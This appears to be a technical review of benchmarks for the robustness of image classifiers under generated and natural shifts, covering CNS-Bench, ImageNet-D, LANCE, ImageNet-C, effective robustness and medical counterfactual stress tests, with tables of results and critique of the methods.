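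To evaluate the filters, the researchers generated snow and cartoon images and had 14 graduate students label about 2,700 difficult ones. Two people looked at each image.

| Filter | Invalid images removed | Valid images wrongly removed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP and text only | 90% | 36% | 65% |
| Four checks | 88% | 12% | 88% |

Wrongly removing images can make a classifier look more robust, because the removed images tend to be the difficult ones. After the CLIP filter, a ResNet-50 seemed to lose less accuracy under the shifts than on the hand-labelled set. Without a filter, it seemed to lose much more. With the four checks, the loss was close to that on the hand-labelled set.

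The labelled images covered only two of the 14 shifts, so the filter might work less well on the other 12. People also checked 300 random images from the finished benchmark and found three that did not show the right class. This 1% error rate is too low to explain the larger drops in accuracy, although the errors could be concentrated at high severities.

The benchmark uses a seed only if its images pass at all six severities. Of 420,000 generated images, 192,168 remain, or 32,028 per severity. This rule keeps the scenes the same at every severity but excludes those in which the object disappears at the highest one, so the remaining scenes are probably easier than average. The ResNet-50 in the main study classifies 91% of the unshifted images correctly, compared with 80% of the ImageNet validation images. Part of this difference comes from the 100 classes chosen, which Dünkel and colleagues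 found easier than the full 1,000. Accuracy fell by similar amounts under snow and cartoon shifts for both sets of classes.

The filter may also favour certain classifiers. Dünkel and colleagues avoided filters trained on ImageNet to avoid favouring ImageNet classifiers, but their checks keep images that CLIP and DINOv2 still recognise. The ten networks with the lowest relative errors in their results are all versions of CLIP or DINOv2. These networks were trained on far more images than most of the others, so their lead may be real, but the benchmark can't show whether it comes from the training data or the filter.

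### Results for more than 40 classifiers

The main comparison of designs uses five networks of roughly similar size, all trained on ImageNet with labels. ViT is a vision transformer, and DeiT3 is a similar network with a newer training recipe. ResNet-152 is a convolutional network, and ConvNeXt is a newer one. VMamba is a state-space model, which processes the patches of an image in sequence along several paths.

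| Network | Relative error | Corruption error | Accuracy, unshifted | Accuracy, severity 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.926 | 0.569 | 87% | 69% |
| ResNet-152 | 0.790 | 0.498 | 89% | 73% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.686 | 0.359 | 93% | 79% |
| DeiT3-B | 0.610 | 0.396 | 91% | 79% |
| VMamba-B | 0.574 | 0.371 | 91% | 80% |

Lower errors are better. The two error columns are relative mCE and mCE, calculated as for ImageNet-C but without multiplying by 100.

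Dünkel and colleagues conclude from the relative errors that state-space models are more robust than transformers and convolutional networks. But ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, has the lowest corruption error because it starts from higher accuracy, and VMamba, a state-space model, leads it by only one point at the highest severity. The order of ConvNeXt and DeiT3, a transformer, is just as uncertain, since DeiT3 has the lower relative error but ConvNeXt does better after correcting for each network's accuracy on unshifted images with a fitted line.

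Higher accuracy on unshifted images (clean accuracy) helps more under some shifts than others. Vendrow and colleagues tested many ImageNet networks on 23 generated shifts. On average, placing objects "in the water" lowered accuracy about as much as placing them under "studio lighting", but networks with higher clean accuracy had a larger advantage on the water images than on the studio-lighting images. Across the 23 shifts, clean accuracy generally helped more with new backgrounds than with new lighting.

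CNS-Bench also compares ways of training the same ViT. Pretraining on a larger labelled collection lowers its relative error from 0.926 to 0.722. Self-supervised pretraining, which uses no labels, gives 0.636 with DINO, 0.669 with MoCo v3 and 0.732 with MAE. Dünkel and colleagues conclude that self-supervised pretraining improves robustness more than extra labelled data does, but MAE gives a slightly higher relative error than the extra data. The paper's appendix also gives 0.676 for DINO, which would put it just behind MoCo v3.

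Rankings can also change with severity. Under the painting shift, ViT loses less accuracy than the other four networks at low severity but does worse than them at high severity. Under the cartoon shift, the order is the same at every severity. Dünkel and colleagues count two networks as tied if their accuracies, plus or minus one standard error, overlap. This is a fairly weak test, so some of the smaller rank changes may be due to chance. Averaging over severities would hide the change under the painting shift, so a user whose images look only slightly painted might choose the wrong network.

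### Failure points

Because each scene appears at several severities, a test can record where a network first goes wrong. For a classifier f, a scene X and its correct class c, the failure point is

$$s_{\text{fail}} = \min\{s : f(X(s)) \neq c\}$$

Suppose a network recognises a fox at severities 0, 0.5 and 1, calls it a wolf at 1.5 and gets it right again at 2. Its failure point is still 1.5. Because only six severities are tested, the failure point is also only accurate to within 0.5.

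Failure points show whether networks fail gradually or all at once. Under snow, the number of failures rises slowly with severity. Under the cartoon style, most failures occur around severity 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that classifiers may switch to the ImageNet class "comic book" there. That counts as an error, but "comic book" is arguably a reasonable label for a cartoon of a fox, so the score partly depends on which labels are available. Under the painting style, ConvNeXt's failures rise sharply at severity 1.5, while DeiT3's increase gradually.

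### Comparison with real weather

Generated snow is useful for testing only if it affects a classifier roughly as real snow does. Dünkel and colleagues checked this with *OOD-CV* (2021), a collection of real photographs, each labelled with the condition that differs from the training images. The collection covers ten object categories and five kinds of change: shape, pose, texture, context and weather. An extended version, *OOD-CV-v2* (2023), adds occlusion.

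They trained a ResNet-50 on the 8,627 OOD-CV training images and tested it on the weather photographs and on generated images of the same ten categories in snow, fog and rain. For the generated images, they raised the maximum severity to 3 and kept the adapters on for 85% of the steps, so these images differ somewhat from those in the main benchmark.

On the generated images, accuracy stayed around 95% up to severity 1.5 and began to fall at 2, most of all in fog. On the real photographs it was much lower:

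| Weather in the photograph | Photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 273 | 70.3% |
| Rain | 74 | 66.2% |
| Fog | 24 | 62.5% |
| Unclear | 129 | 66.7% |

OOD-CV labels these photographs only as "weather", so Dünkel and colleagues used CLIP to sort them. For fog, 15 of 24 photographs were classified correctly, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 79%.

Accuracy on the generated images stayed above these figures. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that the real photographs are harder for reasons besides the weather, such as noise, small size and poor quality. They show examples in which an object is partly hidden or cut off at the edge. The table offers some support, since accuracy is about the same on photographs with unclear weather as on those with obvious snow or rain.

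But Dünkel and colleagues offer this explanation only as a hypothesis. The generated weather might also be too mild, or the filter might have removed too many difficult scenes. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities. A better test would be to photograph the same objects with the same camera in clear weather and in fog, then compare the drop in accuracy with the drop on generated fog.

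They also offer evidence that the styles are realistic. They trained a ResNet-50 further on equal parts generated and ImageNet images. Its accuracy on the paintings, cartoons and other depictions in ImageNet-R rose from 27.3% to 37.6%, while its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell by two points. The generated styles clearly help a model recognise real artwork. This result isn't evidence about whether the generated weather is realistic, because the eight styles were based mainly on ImageNet-R and the weather was not.

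### Keeping only the difficult images

Unlike CNS-Bench, which tries to keep every valid image, easy or hard, *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) deliberately keeps only hard ones. Its prompts pair each of 113 object categories with one of 468 backgrounds, 47 textures or 32 materials, as in "a backpack in the wheat field" or "a backpack made of leather", which gives 61,811 combinations. Another dataset has the same name, so it is worth checking which one a paper uses.

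Most of the resulting images were easy. A large version of CLIP got about 94% to 96% of them right, compared with 75% on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues then kept only the images that three versions of CLIP and a ResNet-50 all got wrong. People checked that the object was still recognisable or at least usable for its normal purpose. The final set has 4,835 images.

Accuracy on this set is very low. ResNet-101, for example, falls from 67.7% on ImageNet to 12.6%, and another version of CLIP falls from 68.0% to 21.9%. Neither network was used to select the images, so different networks share many failures. But the scores are a poor guide to how often a network fails on generated images in general.

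Suppose someone builds a test set from a pool of 1,000 generated images by keeping only the 50 that one network, the selector, misclassifies.

| Network | Errors in the whole pool | Errors among the 50 kept | Accuracy on the pool | Accuracy on the 50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selector | 50 | 50 | 95% | 0% |
| Network X | 60 | 40 | 94% | 20% |
| Network Y | 100 | 25 | 90% | 50% |

Network X makes fewer errors than network Y overall, but it scores lower on the selected images because it makes the same mistakes as the selector. In general,

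$$\text{accuracy on selected images} = 1 - \frac{\text{images that both networks get wrong}}{\text{images that the selector gets wrong}}$$

A network's score on selected images depends on how robust it is and how similar it is to the selector. A score of 20% on these images therefore can't be compared with an average of 80% on CNS-Bench or ImageNet-C.

When Zhang and colleagues applied the same selection to ordinary ImageNet photographs, the version of CLIP that scored 21.9% on ImageNet-D scored 11.1% on the selected ones. Selecting images that models misclassify can therefore produce very low scores without any new background, texture or material.

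Zhang and colleagues had models that answer questions about images choose between only two labels, the correct one and the wrong one that CLIP found most likely. Guessing would score 50%, so LLaVA's 49.7% is no better than chance, and MiniGPT-4's 72.0% doesn't show that it is six times as good as ResNet-101.

The total also depends on the share of images that test each type of shift, and 78% of the selected images test backgrounds. ResNet-101 has a higher total than the transformer ViT-B/16 (12.6% against 12.0%), but ViT-B/16 would lead by 15.0% to 13.2% if backgrounds, textures and materials had equal weight.

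ImageNet-D is still useful for finding specific mistakes, such as a bench in a swimming pool that CLIP labels "swimming trunks". To estimate how common such mistakes are, people would need to check a random sample of all the generated images in the same way they checked ImageNet-D's. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy on all the generated images for only one network.

They also trained a ResNet-18 further on generated images that the selecting networks had classified correctly. Its accuracy on ImageNet-D rose to 27.9%, compared with 10.4% after the same amount of extra training on ImageNet photographs. On ObjectNet, a set of real photographs of everyday objects in varied settings, the difference was only 1.3 points (26.1% against 24.8%). Most of the gain on ImageNet-D is therefore probably because the model had trained on images from the same generator.

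### Editing real photographs

Another approach changes one thing in a real photograph. In *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023), a captioning program described each photograph, and a language model changed one part of the caption, such as the background, an adjective or another object. A diffusion model then edited the photograph to match the new caption while keeping the rest as similar as possible.

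They used ImageNet photographs from 15 classes in which classifiers often rely on the surroundings. They also passed the photographs through the diffusion model without changing the caption, to check whether the generator itself caused errors. Accuracies are in per cent:

| Network | Original | Reconstructed, no edit | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9 | 79.9 | 74.0 |
| ViT-B | 85.4 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
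| ConvNeXt | 85.4 | 85.2 | 81.2 |
| CLIP | 56.3 | 55.9 | 48.3 |

The reconstructions changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points, so traces left by the generator don't explain the drops on their own. Edits to the background had the largest effect. The method also revealed unexpected weaknesses. For instance, ResNet-50 recognised a dog sled pulled by huskies, but not after an edit turned the huskies into schnauzers.

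However, wrong labels could explain much of the drop. People judged that the original label was still plausible for 95% of a sample of 50 edited images. If the other 5% no longer show the object, that alone would account for about four of the 5.8 points ResNet-50 lost. One edit to an image labelled "space bar" replaced the typewriter with a stapler. Prabhu and colleagues acknowledge that such failures can distort the result but consider them too rare to matter much. Yet even a few per cent of wrong labels matter, because the drops are only four to eight points.

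### The same networks on generated shifts and ImageNet-C

Dünkel and colleagues also tested their five main designs on three ImageNet-C corruptions. The ranking changed between corruptions and, for contrast, between the seven severities they tested. Rank changes with severity are therefore not unique to generated images.

Published overall scores on both kinds of test exist for three networks. The ImageNet-C figures come from Du, Li and Xu (2024). *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* labels these figures mCE but describes the benchmark as having 19 distortions, so only the order and the rough gaps are safe to compare. Lower is better in every column.

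| Network | ImageNet-C | CNS-Bench corruption error | CNS-Bench relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 47.8 | 0.569 | 0.926 |
| DeiT-B | 36.7 | 0.437 | 0.746 |
| VMamba-B | 35.7 | 0.371 | 0.574 |

(DeiT-B is an older network than the DeiT3-B in the main comparison.)

The order is the same in every column, but the gaps differ. On ImageNet-C, DeiT-B is 92% of the way from ViT to VMamba. On CNS-Bench, it is 67% of the way by corruption error and 51% by relative error. VMamba's lead over DeiT-B is clear on generated shifts but could be missed on ImageNet-C alone. The two papers may have used different versions of VMamba-B, which could explain some of the difference.

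*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) also found that state-space models lost less accuracy than ConvNeXt on common digital corruptions, which agrees with the relative errors on CNS-Bench. On images with edited objects and backgrounds, state-space models beat all the transformers and matched or beat ConvNeXt.

For networks that differ in data augmentation, the rankings separate completely. Zhang and colleagues tested a standard ResNet-50 and four versions with augmentation on both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-D:

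| Training | ImageNet-C, mCE (lower is better) | ImageNet-D, accuracy (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.7 | 10.2% |
| SIN | 78.5 | 8.8% |
| ANT | 76.7 | 10.1% |
| AugMix | 74.7 | 8.8% |
| DeepAugment | 70.3 | 9.4% |

Standard training performs worst on ImageNet-C but best on ImageNet-D. DeepAugment improves mCE by 11.4 points but doesn't improve accuracy on ImageNet-D. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-C doesn't accurately represent real robustness in their setting.

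That conclusion goes further than the evidence. All five networks misclassify about nine in ten images, which leaves little room for differences, and their accuracies are within 1.5 points of each other. The selection also used a ResNet-50, the same design as all five. These augmentations might improve accuracy on the whole pool of generated images without helping on the hardest ones. CNS-Bench could provide a fairer test, but its published results include none of these augmented networks.

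The rankings agree for three networks of different designs on an unselected set, but disagree for five networks with different augmentation on a selected set. These results don't show whether the augmentation or the selection causes the disagreement.

### Control, cost and errors

The methods give a builder different kinds of control, and each has its own typical errors.

| Method | What the builder controls | Main cost | Typical errors |
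|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Type and strength of a digital change to a real photograph | Little computing | Contains no new backgrounds, and its weather is only an overlay |
| Dataset Interfaces | Any shift that a prompt can describe, but not its strength | One learned word per class, and many discarded images | The filter can remove whole classes from a shift |
| CNS-Bench | Type and strength of a generated shift, with a similar layout | One adapter per class and shift | Severity is uneven, and the filter may favour some networks |
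| ImageNet-D | Object with a background, texture or material | A large pool of images and many human checks | Selection lowers scores and can change rankings |
| LANCE | One described feature of a real photograph | A caption and an edit for every image | Some edits remove the labelled object |

With Dataset Interfaces, 80% of images "in the grass" passed the filter, compared with 59% in fog, 48% in rain and 30% with a person beside the object. Vendrow and colleagues then left out any class with fewer than five remaining images, so scores for different shifts can cover different classes. Each drop in score still compares the same classes with and without the shift.

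Training the adapters for CNS-Bench took about 2,000 GPU hours, and generating the images took about 350. At that rate, adding one more shift for the same 100 classes would take roughly 170 hours, and covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take about ten times as long. Testing the classifiers took another 1,000 hours.

More computation won't remove every unwanted difference. Dünkel and colleagues warn that the generator's training data can link a shift with other changes, so a classifier that fails on generated snow may be reacting to another change that appeared with the snow. A test builder can check for this by comparing images at severity 0 and severity 2.5 for other differences, just as Vendrow and colleagues found that food was missing from the plates.

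## Checking which test sets predict performance on real photographs

Corrupted and generated images are substitutes for the photographs a classifier will receive in use. Even ImageNet-ES, which varies real light, consists of photographs of a screen instead of real objects. A substitute is good enough for choosing between classifiers if it ranks them in the same order as real photographs would.

To check this, researchers test many classifiers on an artificial set and on a set with a natural shift, a difference found in images that people collected from the world and did not alter or generate. They then calculate the correlation between the two lists of scores. Five natural-shift sets for ImageNet classifiers come up repeatedly:

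- **ImageNet-V2** consists of new photographs, which its builders collected by repeating the procedure for ImageNet's own test images.
- **ImageNet-A** contains photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified.
- **ImageNet-R** contains paintings, cartoons, toys and other depictions of objects from 200 ImageNet categories.
- **ImageNet-Sketch** contains hand-drawn sketches of ImageNet objects.
- **ObjectNet** contains photographs of everyday objects, turned at random or taken against varied backgrounds and from varied viewpoints.

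ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch consist of artwork and other depictions, so a test set whose results match theirs may still be a poor predictor of performance on real photographs.

### Robustness beyond clean accuracy

Scores on two test sets can correlate simply because better classifiers do better on everything. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found a strong, nearly linear relation between clean accuracy and accuracy on shifted images. It held for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images and wildlife photographs, across classifiers with different designs, settings, training times and amounts of training data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) notes that several earlier benchmark papers had reported the same pattern.

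A useful artificial test should therefore reveal something that clean accuracy does not. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a way to separate the two. They plot clean accuracy against shifted accuracy for standard networks and fit a line, after stretching both axes with the logit function, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). The line gives an expected shifted accuracy β(x) for any clean accuracy x:

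$$\text{logit}(\beta(x)) = a \cdot \text{logit}(x) + b$$

The effective robustness of a network f is the amount by which it beats this expectation:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f))$$

A second measure, relative robustness, is the change in a network's accuracy on the shifted test set when a method is applied to it. The invented example below uses a = 1 and b = −0.5 and gives accuracies in per cent.

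| Network | Clean accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Expected shifted accuracy | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | 80.0 | 70.8 | 70.8 | 0 | – |
| With method X | 75.0 | 68.0 | 64.5 | +3.5 | −2.8 |
| With method Y | 84.0 | 76.1 | 76.1 | 0 | +5.3 |

Method X makes a network more accurate on shifted images than its clean accuracy predicts, but it lowers clean accuracy so much that the network gets more shifted images wrong than before. Method Y is the better choice in practice, although its whole gain comes from higher clean accuracy. Taori and colleagues recommend that a robustness method should both raise accuracy on shifted images and raise it beyond what clean accuracy predicts.

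Real methods can behave like method X. Taori and colleagues tested networks on short runs of similar video frames and counted the worst answer in each run. On one such set, networks trained on adversarial examples averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness but −8.5 points of relative robustness.

Effective robustness depends on the line fitting well, which it does not always do. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some corruptions in CIFAR-10-C and for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the relation can reverse, so that networks with higher clean accuracy do worse on shifted images. Noisy data combined with nuisance features, which are image properties unrelated to the label, can be enough to cause this. For such data, high clean accuracy is a reason for caution, and the line has to be fitted to results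 on the shift in question.

### Results for 204 networks

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions, including 38 corruptions, adversarial attacks and seven natural shifts. They list 78 networks with standard training, 86 with a design or training method meant to improve robustness, and 30 that learned from much more data. (These counts add up to 194.)

For the standard networks, clean accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNet-V2 with an r² that rounds to 1.00, and accuracy on ObjectNet with an r² of 0.95. For the other networks, Taori and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between effective robustness on corruptions and on ImageNet-V2, so one accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. The correlation between effective robustness on adversarial attacks and on ImageNet-V2 was −0.05.

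The low figures may be partly due to how little effective robustness varied on ImageNet-V2. Among networks more accurate than a ResNet-50, the largest effective robustness that Taori and colleagues highlight on this test set is 2.1 points. But they reached similar conclusions when they compared the artificial tests with the other natural shifts, so the small range is probably not the whole explanation.

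Training on more data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, but it did not always work. Networks trained on a billion Instagram images scored up to 1.5 points higher than expected on ImageNet-V2, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images from a Google collection scored 0.2 points lower than expected.

Robustness to some individual corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, correlated more closely with robustness to shifts between datasets than did average robustness over all corruptions. Yet networks trained on brightened or blurred images had no substantial effective robustness on those shifts, so a corruption that indicates natural robustness fairly well can still be of little use for training it.

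ImageNet-A behaved differently from the other natural sets because its builders used a ResNet-50 to select the images. Networks with lower clean accuracy than that ResNet-50 scored close to 0.5%, the accuracy of random guessing among 200 categories. Above the ResNet-50's clean accuracy, each additional percentage point came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. The set therefore hides differences between weaker networks and magnifies those between stronger ones. The selection of ImageNet-D raises a similar problem.

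### Real blur, artwork and shop fronts

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues viewed ImageNet-C more favourably. They collected 1,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet categories by searching Flickr for the category names together with the word "blurry". Every method that improved results on ImageNet-C also improved results on these photographs, including larger networks, self-attention (which helps a network relate distant parts of an image), pretraining on more data and varied augmentation. The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix had the lowest error on both test sets.

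"The Many Faces of Robustness" concludes that ImageNet-C can track performance on real corruptions. The paper's evidence supports this for blur, which makes up four of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions. The evidence is weaker for noise, snow and fog, for which the paper had no matching photographs.

They also tested augmentation on three natural shifts unrelated to blur. For shop fronts, they trained networks to recognise the type of business in Google Street View images from North America and tested them on images from France. For clothing, they changed the size, zoom, viewpoint or visible part of the garments.

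| Training | Artwork in ImageNet-R, error (%) | French shop fronts, error (%) | Changed clothing photographs, score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 63.9 | 56.7 | 55.1 |
| Speckle noise | 62.1 | 57.4 | 55.8 |
| Painted textures | 58.5 | 59.3 | 57.1 |
| AugMix | 58.9 | 55.4 | 57.3 |
| DeepAugment | 57.8 | 59.1 | 56.3 |

DeepAugment has the lowest error on artwork but does worse than standard training on French shop fronts. AugMix improves results on artwork, shop fronts and clothing, but its gains on shop fronts and clothing are small and similar to its gains on unshifted images. It lowers the shop-front error by 1.3 points on the shifted images, from France, and by 0.6 points on the unshifted ones, from North America. It raises the clothing score by 2.2 points on changed photographs and by 2.8 on unchanged ones.

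The two studies' results are compatible, although they seem to disagree about whether robustness to artificial shifts carries over. Taori and colleagues also found that DeepAugment with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R. Augmentation that helps with corruptions also helps with artwork and real blur, which change texture and fine detail. It does little for ImageNet-V2 or for photographs of shops in another country, which differ in what the photographs show.

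### Benchmarks from six categories of corruption

In their second study, Laugros and colleagues asked which mixture of corruptions best predicts natural robustness. They calculated the overlap score of every pair among 40 corruptions, which gave each corruption a list of 40 scores. A clustering program then grouped corruptions with similar lists. They increased the number of groups until the lists within a group had an average correlation above 0.5, which took six groups.

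Five of the six categories have a clear theme: spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts such as noise, and colour distortions. The sixth is a mixture. Of the 21 networks in the study, 15 had robustness training or a special design, and the other six were their plain counterparts. Laugros and colleagues measured robustness by how much accuracy the networks lost.

They then built thousands of benchmarks at random, each with k corruptions from each of n categories. They built 1,000 for every combination of n and k they tried. For each benchmark, they calculated the correlation between the 21 networks' losses on it and on a natural-shift set. The table shows the average correlations. The last column gives the range for two existing benchmarks, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P (a related set of image sequences with slight alterations).

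| Natural-shift set | Six corruptions from two categories | Six corruptions from six categories | 18 corruptions from six categories | ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.667 | 0.701 | 0.729 | 0.561–0.642 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.635 | 0.678 | 0.707 | 0.437–0.565 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.651 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.511–0.641 |
| ObjectNet | 0.695 | 0.757 | 0.796 | 0.807–0.823 |
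| ImageNet-V2 | 0.691 | 0.751 | 0.785 | 0.857–0.920 |
| Mean | 0.668 | 0.716 | 0.748 | 0.650–0.702 |

Choosing six corruptions from more categories raised the correlation for every natural set. Increasing the number of corruptions from six to 18 raised it again. On average, six corruptions chosen at random, one from each category, did better than either existing benchmark, even though ImageNet-C has 15.

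Balance between the categories also mattered. Laugros and colleagues took benchmarks with two corruptions from each category and swapped corruptions at random, so that some categories gained members and others lost them. The average correlation fell from 0.740 for the balanced benchmarks to 0.680 for the least balanced. The published measure of imbalance implies that the least balanced benchmarks had seven of their 12 corruptions in one category and one in each of the others. ImageNet-C is also unbalanced, because many of its corruptions damage texture.

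The differences are consistent but modest, and 21 networks is a small sample. A single correlation of 0.7 from 21 networks has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.38 to 0.87. Averaging over 1,000 benchmarks does not narrow this interval, because every benchmark uses the same networks. Comparisons between columns are more reliable than the individual figures, because any peculiarity of these networks affects every column.

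The existing benchmarks predict performance better on ImageNet-V2 and slightly better on ObjectNet. Laugros and colleagues do not settle why this happens for ImageNet-V2. Clean accuracy may be part of the reason, because accuracy on ImageNet-V2 follows it almost exactly. Any benchmark on which losses also follow clean accuracy will therefore correlate well with ImageNet-V2.

This could also explain why the two studies' correlations with the natural test set ImageNet-V2 differ so much. Laugros and colleagues found correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 for existing benchmarks, while Taori and colleagues found 0.24 for corruptions. Laugros and colleagues used accuracy lost, which can still depend on clean accuracy, while Taori and colleagues removed the effect of clean accuracy. The studies also used different networks and corruptions, so this is only a likely explanation. The lower figure is more relevant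 to someone choosing between networks of equal clean accuracy.

### Do networks keep their order from one corruption to the next?

A newer study of 27 ImageNet networks gives indirect evidence on this. Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, try to predict shifted accuracy from clean images alone. They show a network 2,000 pairs of images from the same category and 2,000 pairs from different categories, and measure how far apart its output probabilities are for each pair:

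$$\text{STAMP} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared difference, same category}}{\text{mean squared difference, different categories}}$$

The score is close to 1 if the network gives similar answers for all pictures of pelicans and different answers for pictures of jeeps. For ordinary photographs, each network's confidence is first adjusted so that the outputs are comparable.

Across the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between this score and accuracy averaged 0.876 and ranged from 0.756 for contrast to 0.929 for brightness. It was about 0.89 for all three types of noise and lower for fog (0.838), pixelation (0.837) and glass blur (0.813).

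Mahbub and Biswas do not report how the networks' order on one corruption compares with their order on another, but their figures set limits on it. If a score has rank correlations r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub> with accuracy on two test sets, the correlation between the two sets must satisfy

$$r_{12} \geq r_1 r_2 - \sqrt{(1 - r_1^2)(1 - r_2^2)}$$

This gives a minimum of 0.72 for snow and brightness, 0.46 for brightness and contrast, and 0.23 for contrast and glass blur, the least certain pair. The true values could be much higher. So no two corruptions gave unrelated or opposite rankings of the 27 networks, though a test using contrast alone might rank them quite differently from one using glass blur.

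The same calculation works for natural shifts. The score had a rank correlation of 0.905 with ImageNet-C as a whole, 0.984 with ObjectNet, 0.928 with ImageNet-A and 0.911 with ImageNet-R. The networks' rankings on ImageNet-C must therefore have had a correlation of at least 0.81 with their rankings on ObjectNet, 0.68 with those on ImageNet-A and 0.65 with those on ImageNet-R.

This is much higher than the average correlation of 0.10 that Laugros and colleagues found for corruptions from different categories, but the two results are not directly comparable because Laugros and colleagues compared accuracy lost, while Mahbub and Biswas compared accuracy itself. Clean accuracy alone gives most networks a similar rank on every set. On Dollar Street, a collection of 1,600 photographs from households with different incomes, clean accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.902 with shifted accuracy, compared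 with 0.940 for STAMP.

Mahbub and Biswas also calculated correlations with the effect of clean accuracy removed. These were 0.662 for ImageNet-C and 0.949 or 0.935 for ObjectNet (the paper gives both figures). They imply a remaining correlation of at least 0.35 between ImageNet-C and ObjectNet, so ImageNet-C results helped somewhat to predict ObjectNet results beyond what clean accuracy could, at least for these networks. For ImageNet-R, the figures do not guarantee a positive correlation.

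The 27 networks differ mainly in design and size. Mahbub and Biswas left out the self-supervised networks in their collection because the layers that produce those networks' labels did not work. They also did not set out to compare augmentation methods. In the other studies, robustness to corruptions most often failed to carry over to real photographs in those comparisons.

### Generated medical images and real scanners

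Generated images could match a natural shift more closely than corruptions do. The comparison of CNS-Bench with OOD-CV did not settle whether they do for weather. Medical images allow a cleaner check because hospitals record which scanner made each image.

In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained one generative model on chest X-rays and another on mammograms. Each model encodes a patient's image, changes one recorded property, and decodes the result into a new image. For example, changing the make of scanner should produce an image that looks like the same patient on a different machine.

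Stammel and colleagues trained classifiers to detect pneumonia in X-rays or judge breast density in mammograms. They used three classifier designs, each trained from three random starting points, on images from one scanner or from patients of one recorded sex. They then measured how performance changed on generated images, real images from the other group, and original images with a digital change to gamma, contrast, brightness, sharpness or blur. They matched the real groups by diagnosis, and by age for the X-rays, so that a different mix of patients would not distort the comparison.

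The table gives the correlation between the change on each artificial test and the change on real images. Kendall's τ, which depends only on order, is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.

| Shift | Generated images, correlation | Best digital change, correlation | Generated images, τ | Best digital change, τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
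| X-rays, recorded sex | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.36 or less |
| X-rays, both | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Mammograms, scanner | 0.69 | lower | 0.53 | lower |

Generated images also predicted whether performance would rise or fall. The predicted direction was correct for every classifier under the scanner shift and the combined shift in X-rays, for 96% of cases in mammograms, and for 83% under the change of recorded sex. On Philips scanners, the predicted change in average precision (a score from 0 to 1) was off by 0.017 on average, compared with 0.041 to 0.045 for the digital changes. But most of the digital changes were slightly closer to the real result for one of the three mammogram scanners, and the generated images greatly underestimated the drop for another.

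Because these correlations combine several shifts, they do not show how well the test ranks classifiers under the same shift. The X-ray scanner shift has results for nine classifiers on each of two scanners, which makes 153 pairs of results. A τ of 0.49 means that the test put 114 pairs in the right order. Performance fell on one scanner and rose on the other. If that was true of every classifier, the 81 pairs that compare the two scanners were all correct, which leaves only 33 correct out of the 72 pairs within a scanner, slightly worse than guessing. The test would then have predicted which scanner lowers performance but not which classifier is most robust to it.

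The same arithmetic gives a better result for the recorded-sex shift, where at least 49 of the 72 pairs within a shift must have been in the right order. Stammel and colleagues give no significance tests because the observations are not fully independent. Some groups also contain few pneumonia cases, with a minimum of 54 among 2,958 images.

This success may not carry over to ordinary photographs. The generative models had trained on images from the target scanners, though without diagnoses, so they were not simulating a condition absent from their training data. X-rays are also far more uniform than street scenes, and hospitals already record the scanner's make, a simple label. Doing the same for fog would require many photographs with reliable records of the fog, and fog tends to come with other differences in light, season and place.

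The digital changes were also a fairly weak baseline. Stammel and colleagues used only five, each at a single strength, and the classifiers had been trained with colour changes and blurring. They present the five as examples of common stress tests, not as the best possible predictors.

### One network's standing on different sets

The choice of test set matters even more when networks were trained on different data. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) compares the share of clean accuracy that networks keep on natural shifts with the share they keep on artificial ones, such as corruptions and painted textures. This selection covers networks from 2022 or earlier, before DINOv2. All figures are percentages.

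| Network | Clean accuracy | Kept on natural shifts | Kept on artificial shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-L2 (Noisy Student) | 88.3 | 80.7 | 81.9 |
| FixResNeXt-101 | 86.4 | 79.5 | 65.6 |
| ViT-L/16 | 85.2 | 66.2 | 70.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.5 | 93.8 | 67.6 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 63.3 | 76.7 | 56.7 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 59.8 | 70.7 | 39.9 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 44.3 | 38.8 | 64.7 |

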